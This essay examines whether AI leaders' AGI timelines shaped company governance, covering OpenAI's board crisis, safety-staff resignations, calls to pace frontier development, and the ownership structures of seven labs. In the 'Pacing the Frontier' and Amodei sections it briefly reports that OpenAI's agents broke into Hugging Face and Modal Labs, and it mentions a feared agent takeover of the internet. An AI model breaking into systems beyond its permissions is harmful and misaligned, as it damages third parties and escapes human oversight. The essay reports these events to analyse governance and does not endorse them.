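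Sutskever's actions are also hard to reconcile with the popular account of a battle over speed. He had written four months earlier that superintelligence might arrive by the end of the decade, and he did more than anyone to start the process of removing Altman, yet he changed sides within three days. His estimate of what would happen to OpenAI clearly changed over that weekend, while his forecast for superintelligence is unlikely to have changed. Beliefs about how soon AGI would come were part of the background in November 2023, but the popular account is mostly an interpretation that other people added.

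### The 2024 departures and the right to warn

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The team studied how to make smarter-than-human AI systems safe. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it promised.

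Leike explained his resignation publicly, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for "the next generations of models", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). His team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power over the previous few months.

Such delays are much more serious on a short timeline. Leike had signed the same July 2023 forecast as Sutskever, 78 months before the end of 2029. Four lost months would be about 5% of that time, compared with less than 1% if superintelligence were forty years away. Leike did not make this calculation in public, but it may help explain why he resigned over what most researchers would consider an ordinary budget dispute.

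Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, was more explicit. Fortune (2024) reported that he believed the company was "fairly close" to developing AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". His timeline was clearly part of his complaint. He suspected that colleagues had resigned for similar reasons, but he could not speak for all of them. Sutskever later gave a different reason for leaving, testifying that he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company.

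Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left that October. He expected to have more impact on policy from a nonprofit, where he could publish freely. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI readiness team. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified in 2026 that people at OpenAI commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined in 2021, but that the company gradually became "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed.

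None of these researchers could direct computing power to safety work or delay a model. A sympathetic board would have been their best hope of being heard, but Toner and McCauley were no longer directors. OpenAI's new board did set up the Safety and Security Committee at the end of May.

In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports their complaint that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised concerns. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They still wanted companies to promise to respect a right to warn, and to keep that promise, but no longer trusted them to supervise themselves in private.

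### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, many current employees and executives signed a much more ambitious statement. It followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

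The statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week later. By the next day, more than 1,200 workers at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. People who expected AGI in 2028 or in 2045 could therefore both sign. OpenAI's endorsement was similarly conditional, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the preparations have to start early, because it will be too late to make them once they are needed.

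The lab leaders who wanted to slow down were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone be careful, but each could gain by racing while the others held back. Labs that face this problem year after year can sometimes solve it themselves, because each expects its rivals to retaliate if it races, but this works less well as AGI gets closer.

Suppose two labs choose each year whether to be careful or to race. Each gains 3 a year if both are careful and 1 if both race. A lab that races while the other is careful gains 5 that year, but the other lab races every year afterwards. Let δ be the probability that the contest continues for another year. Staying careful is worth 3/(1 − δ), while racing now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is better only if δ is above one half.

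If there is a 20% chance each year that someone will build AGI and end the contest, both labs have a reason to stay careful, but if the chance is 60%, each does better by racing. People who think AGI is very close therefore have good reason to distrust voluntary promises between companies and to want a government to enforce them.

### Coxon and Robinson resign

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but did not claim it was fake.

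Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising advanced models, wrote that AI could cause human extinction "in the next few years" (quoted by Newport). Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety resignations or mass statements since 2023 and considered this open support from inside the company one of the main differences.

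These extinction forecasts also imply something about when very powerful AI will arrive. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036 must think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will be capable of doing so by then. If they also think people have an even chance of surviving such AI, they must put the chance of its arriving by then at about 20%.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he forfeited it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, though it shows only that he was sincere. Newport, who is sceptical, recalls an ex-OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that AI was months away from runaway self-improvement.

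Coxon left partly because he expected AGI soon. He said that executives and senior researchers privately shared his fears, and Dario Amodei's public forecasts were also short. Coxon disagreed with them about whether a company with these beliefs should continue its work, not about dates, and he had no formal power to stop it. Anthropic's trustees could have responded by changing the board, but by late October they had not filled its empty seat.

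David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which he explained in The Atlantic on 3 October, had even less to do with when AGI might arrive. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as AI became more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

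Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants. Robinson's argument would apply whether AGI was two years away or twenty, because models could already do damage. A short timeline would only leave less time to change the culture.

### Amodei asks for a law

Amodei was already arguing for stronger regulation before Coxon resigned. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of advanced models and government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He based much of his case on timing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thought AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in that time. If he is right, politicians who wait for AGI before writing a law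 will finish years too late.

In September he went further and called for developers to slow down. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

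At the end of November Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The government would be able to pace development at the frontier.

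He wanted these rules to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied. He still thought a complete pause was "infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic immediately adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

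The 14-day wait is a modest restriction. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, or about 15% of the year. Outside critics say Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would still be about 1.7 times as fast as last year even if all its research stopped during the waits. Research would not stop entirely, because staff could keep using older models.

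Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but doubts his larger strategy. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race too. He also thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small.

Amodei's September essay is the best evidence that a changed forecast has moved a lab leader towards public regulation. He explained why he had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 and what had changed his mind, beginning with faster progress. But he was making a public argument as the head of a company that was about to sell shares. He had also asked the Senate in July 2023 to regulate AI, so the change was mainly in how much regulation he wanted.

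Other good reasons to prefer laws have little to do with timelines. Amodei pointed out that some agreements between competitors to slow down would be legally difficult without government support. A law would also bind his rivals, which helps any company already paying for precautions. The Hugging Face attack made the danger concrete for people who had no view about AGI. By late November, new restrictions on AI had a better chance of passing because control of Congress was about to change.

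The employees' choices suggest another reason. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used the strongest power the company's safeguards gave them, and their attempt failed within days. The researchers who resigned in 2024 had no such power. By 2026 staff worried about AI had seen both attempts, and even someone who expected AGI in 2050 might have concluded that a lab cannot reliably restrain itself.

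## Comparing the structures of other AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave outsiders unusual power over their boards, and leaders at both companies expect AGI soon. Two companies are too few to show that the expectation caused the structure. If it did, other developers should have similar structures when their leaders expect AGI soon and ordinary ones when their leaders think it is far off.

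The leaders of Google DeepMind, xAI, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek all talk about building AGI or something beyond it, but none of the five companies is known to have a charity or trust that chooses its directors. DeepMind's founders came closest to getting a similar arrangement.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that his estimates for human-level AGI centred on 2028.

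Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. That month, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. The board's purpose became public five years later. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology "whenever it may be created". All three DeepMind founders reportedly sat on the board. Most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous, and neither company has published the agreement.

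OpenAI later excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence in much the same way. DeepMind's agreement, as Hodson describes it, contains no date or probability for AGI. The founders could have wanted the agreement whether they expected AGI in 2025 or 2075, so it shows that they took AGI seriously but doesn't show that they thought it was close.

The agreement also did little for DeepMind in the period before AGI, when Google had an ordinary owner's power over its budget, products and staff. For example, DeepMind had set up an independent panel to review its health care work, but in 2018 Google moved that work into its own new health division, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*.

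Accounts differ on how much the founders cared about the board when they chose a buyer. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, called Google's offer to create the board a strong reason for choosing Google, in a Guardian article reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, but he admitted that he did not know the details of the negotiations. *Book review*, a forum post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, says that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, but Hassabis was recalling his motives about a decade later.

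DeepMind's founders did not have to choose between computing power and an ethics board, because Google could offer both. Facebook also wanted DeepMind, but according to Machine Heart's *Zuckerberg's Two Mistakes That Let Google Snag DeepMind*, a summary of part of Mallaby's book, Mark Zuckerberg's lack of enthusiasm for AI safety was part of why he lost it.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

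DeepMind's founders later asked Google for more autonomy. One idea was a legal structure that nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). It is unclear whether the original agreement about AGI is still in force.

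DeepMind's founders reportedly based their argument on how powerful AGI would be, not when it would arrive. Google had a strong position regardless of their timelines, because DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 even after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. If DeepMind had left and lost those customers, it would have needed about £336 million a year from someone else to keep operating at the same size.

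DeepMind had some leverage over Google. Hodson points out that many employees were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's staff successfully used the threat of leaving in 2023, when Microsoft had offered them jobs, but DeepMind's staff never publicly made such a threat.

*Book review* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that an independent lab could raise enough money, though with difficulty. That was much less obvious in 2014. Hassabis might have had a better chance of keeping control if he had waited, but he would have gone without Google's computers in the meantime.

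Google DeepMind's public timeline has since become short. In a safety paper published in April 2025, its researchers considered AGI plausible by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). By then the company had an AGI Safety Council led by Legg (Google DeepMind, 2025), but the council was an internal body and could not protect DeepMind from its owner.

Google changed DeepMind's leadership in August 2026 (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, expected the changes to speed up work on AGI. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the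 changes to delayed models and the loss of prominent staff. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai, and employees told Fortune (2026) that they saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind was saying that AGI was close, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). The new institute will debate safety and how everyone could share in AI-driven growth, but these debates give it no authority over the company.

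In June, Hassabis told an interviewer at Stanford GSB (2026) that the broad outline of DeepMind's original plan had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". His plan for controlling the result went much worse. DeepMind lost independence as AGI seemed to get closer, the opposite of what we would expect if short timelines were enough to produce special safeguards. The founders may still have wanted the safeguards, but they had sold the company and could no longer insist on them.

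### xAI drops its public benefit status

Elon Musk owned his AI company, xAI. It was formed in Nevada as X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business register. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation (PBC), with a duty to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder noted that its structure resembled those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that Nevada law required xAI to publish an annual report and have an outsider assess its impact.

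This restricted the company much less than a charity or trust would have. The stated purpose did not mention AGI, and neither duty gave anyone the power to remove Musk.

xAI dropped even this. 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation* quotes a CNBC investigation that found the change in Nevada's records, and CNBC dated it to May 2024 at the latest. Musk had predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by 2025. He was also suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. If short timelines made founders want public benefit status, this would have been a strange moment to give it up.

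Few people seem to have noticed when xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that had chosen that legal status. The status probably did not restrain xAI much, since its loss went largely unnoticed for a year.

Musk merged xAI with his social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026. He said SpaceX could put AI data centres in orbit. The deal also gave xAI, which had enormous computing bills, access to the money SpaceX could raise.

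*Book review* describes as strange Musk's decision to put his own AI company, xAI, inside a big corporation after he had so often warned against one controlling AI, and raises the possibility that his fear was specific to Google. The 2017 emails suggest a similar answer, since Musk wanted control of OpenAI himself, at least at first. At xAI, he had no co-founder strong enough to refuse him.

### SSI's plan to sell nothing

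Ilya Sutskever refused Musk in 2017, and in 2023 he saw OpenAI's board fail to remove Altman. When he started SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, he announced no charity, trust or profit cap. He tried to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. He said in an interview quoted in GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* that SSI's first product would be safe superintelligence and that the company would "not do anything else up until then". According to Fortune (2024), the founders also said their investors and business model were aligned with this goal, and promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

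A company with no revenue can wait only as long as its money lasts, so this plan depends heavily on timelines. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion before July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest a reported $5 billion more. If SSI still had the full $12 billion and spent $2 billion a year, it could last six years, just past the early end of Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years. Waiting 20 years at that rate would cost $40 billion.

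SSI's costs will probably grow. The company says Nvidia's investment will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said SSI might release something earlier if timelines turned out to be long. He also saw value in letting people experience powerful AI before superintelligence arrived. Even if SSI went straight for superintelligence, he would release it in stages. Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan".

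Of the five companies, Sutskever's is the clearest case of a timeline shaping how a company operates, though it shaped the business plan and not who holds power. Sutskever can change the plan when his forecast changes, and no outsider is known to have the right to hold him to it.

SSI's investors may want Sutskever to change his plan to sell nothing before superintelligence. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that some were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, and that one of them, the fund manager Gavin Baker, had said a first language model was days away. Sutskever had not commented. If SSI does sell a model before superintelligence, he could attribute the decision to a longer timeline, but the release alone would not show whether that or investors' impatience was the reason.

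### Meta and DeepSeek

Zuckerberg controlled Meta long before the company took an interest in AGI. In 2009 the company, then called Facebook, created shares with ten votes each, and it listed on the stock market in 2012. These shares give him about 60% of the votes, although he owns less than 15% of the company. He announced in January 2024 that Meta aimed to build AGI, and wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight".

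Meta did not change its voting rules after either announcement. Its tone on releasing models did change in the 2025 statement, in which Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it made freely available. A new belief about AGI could therefore affect what Meta published while Zuckerberg remained in control. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was much more sceptical that current methods would lead to human-level AI, but his disagreement had no formal effect on the company's governance because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes.

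DeepSeek is also under one person's control. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Chinese company records showed in early 2025 that he controlled about 84% of it. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive in our lifetimes, and that his colleagues had not agreed on a date. He had no immediate plans to raise money from outsiders, and said his main problem was US restrictions on advanced chips.

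DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expected AGI about as soon as the American founders did, but he did not have to negotiate with investors over what would happen when it arrived. Chinese regulators may matter more to DeepSeek than any shareholder, since they can decide which chatbots a company may offer to the public.

### The seven companies side by side

The table gives each leader's forecast from the history above, or a newer one where it exists. For OpenAI, the table uses the claim, covered in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), that its GPT-6 Astra model marks the start of the "AGI era". The companies use different definitions, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

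| Company, year founded | Stated timeline | Legal form | Final control | Term tied to AGI | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | 5 to 10 years (2025); "close" (2026) | Part of Alphabet | Google's two founders, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Ethics board controls AGI; current status unknown | Independence talks failed in 2021; new head in 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2015 | "AGI era" has begun (2026) | PBC under a charity | OpenAI Foundation | Stop-and-assist commitment; Microsoft's AGI clause | Profit caps ended in 2025, AGI clause in 2026 |
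| Anthropic, 2021 | A few years at most (January 2026) | Listed PBC | The Trust elects four of seven directors; founders have 50.1% of general votes | None known | Founders' special share added in 2026 |
| xAI, 2023 | Probably 2025 (2024) | Benefit corporation, now part of SpaceX | Musk | None known | Lost benefit status by May 2024; joined SpaceX in 2026 |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | 2, 5 or 10 years (2024) | Private company | Liang | None known | None known as of early 2025 |
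| SSI, 2024 | 5 to 20 years (2025) | Private company | Not public | Promise to sell nothing before superintelligence | Sutskever now allows for an earlier product |
| Meta, 2004 | Superintelligence "in sight" (2025) | Listed company | Zuckerberg | None known | Voting control unchanged |

### What best explains the pattern

Believing that AGI could arrive soon is not enough to make a company adopt a special governance structure. Leaders at all seven companies have said that AGI or superintelligence could arrive within about ten years, but only OpenAI and Anthropic let a charity or trust choose most of their directors.

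It is harder to tell whether short timelines are *necessary* for these structures. Testing that would require a leading AGI developer whose chief executive expects AGI in, say, 2070, and there isn't one. People with that view have little reason to start such a company. Nonprofit control itself doesn't require any view about AGI, since foundations also control Carlsberg and IKEA.

Timelines at founding fit even worse. In 2011, Legg forecast that AGI was 17 years away, and in 2015 OpenAI's founders said that human-level AI was hard to predict. But Musk said a few months after founding xAI that superintelligence was five or six years away. If anything, founders with more distant or less certain timelines tried harder to limit who could control AGI.

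Founding date is a better predictor of whether a company's founders sought a lasting structure to limit what an owner could do with AGI. Excluding Meta, which was not founded to build AGI, three of the companies were founded before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and three after. The founders of the older three, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all sought such a structure. The founders of xAI, DeepSeek and SSI are not known to have done so. If three of the six had sought one at random, the chance that they would be the three oldest is 1 in 20. This figure overstates the strength of the pattern, because the dividing line was chosen after the pattern was visible.

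One possible reason for the pattern is that investors' timelines mattered more than founders'. As contract theory predicts, investors would have seen giving up control of AGI as a small concession before ChatGPT and a large one afterwards. But there is no direct evidence that investors in xAI or SSI refused to give up control, or that anyone asked them to.

The need for outside capital explains later changes to the companies' structures better than it explains why those structures differ. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI all needed billions from investors. DeepMind could not easily leave Google while it was losing so much money, and OpenAI loosened its profit caps before its largest deal with Microsoft. Altman said in May 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", according to Fortune, although he said he did not want that.

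Control by a dominant owner best fits the differences between these companies' structures. Musk, Zuckerberg and Liang could each decide how to run their companies, and none of them gave an outsider the power to remove him. Google's founders had a majority of Alphabet's votes when DeepMind asked for independence. No one had such control at OpenAI in 2017, when its founders feared giving it to one another, or at Anthropic, where seven founders had to share it. SSI might be an exception, but its voting arrangements are not public.

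This explanation is partly circular. OpenAI had no dominant owner partly because it was a charity, so its structure helped cause the condition that is supposed to explain it. This problem does not apply to Meta and Google, whose founders secured voting control years before AGI was a business plan. Their example suggests that expecting AGI seldom leads people who already have control to give it up.

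The effects of founding date and dominant ownership are also hard to separate, because at least two of the three companies founded after ChatGPT had a dominant owner from the start. A new lab with several equal founders would be a better test.

### Too few companies, too closely related

Seven companies are a small sample, and their choices of structure were not independent. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and then founded xAI. Sutskever went from OpenAI to SSI, and Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The structures of several of these companies may therefore reflect the same long-running argument among a few dozen people who knew each other.

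AI companies also copied each other and learned from each other's failures. xAI's benefit corporation status resembled Anthropic's, and Musk helped start OpenAI as a rival to Google, DeepMind's new owner. Companies with the same structure may therefore have copied it without sharing a forecast. OpenAI and SSI may have had similar forecasts but chosen different structures because they drew different lessons from the same boardroom fight.

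Missing documents are probably the most serious problem. "None known" in the table may only mean that nobody has leaked the contract. DeepMind's agreement about AGI stayed secret for five years after the sale, so another company could have a similar one today.
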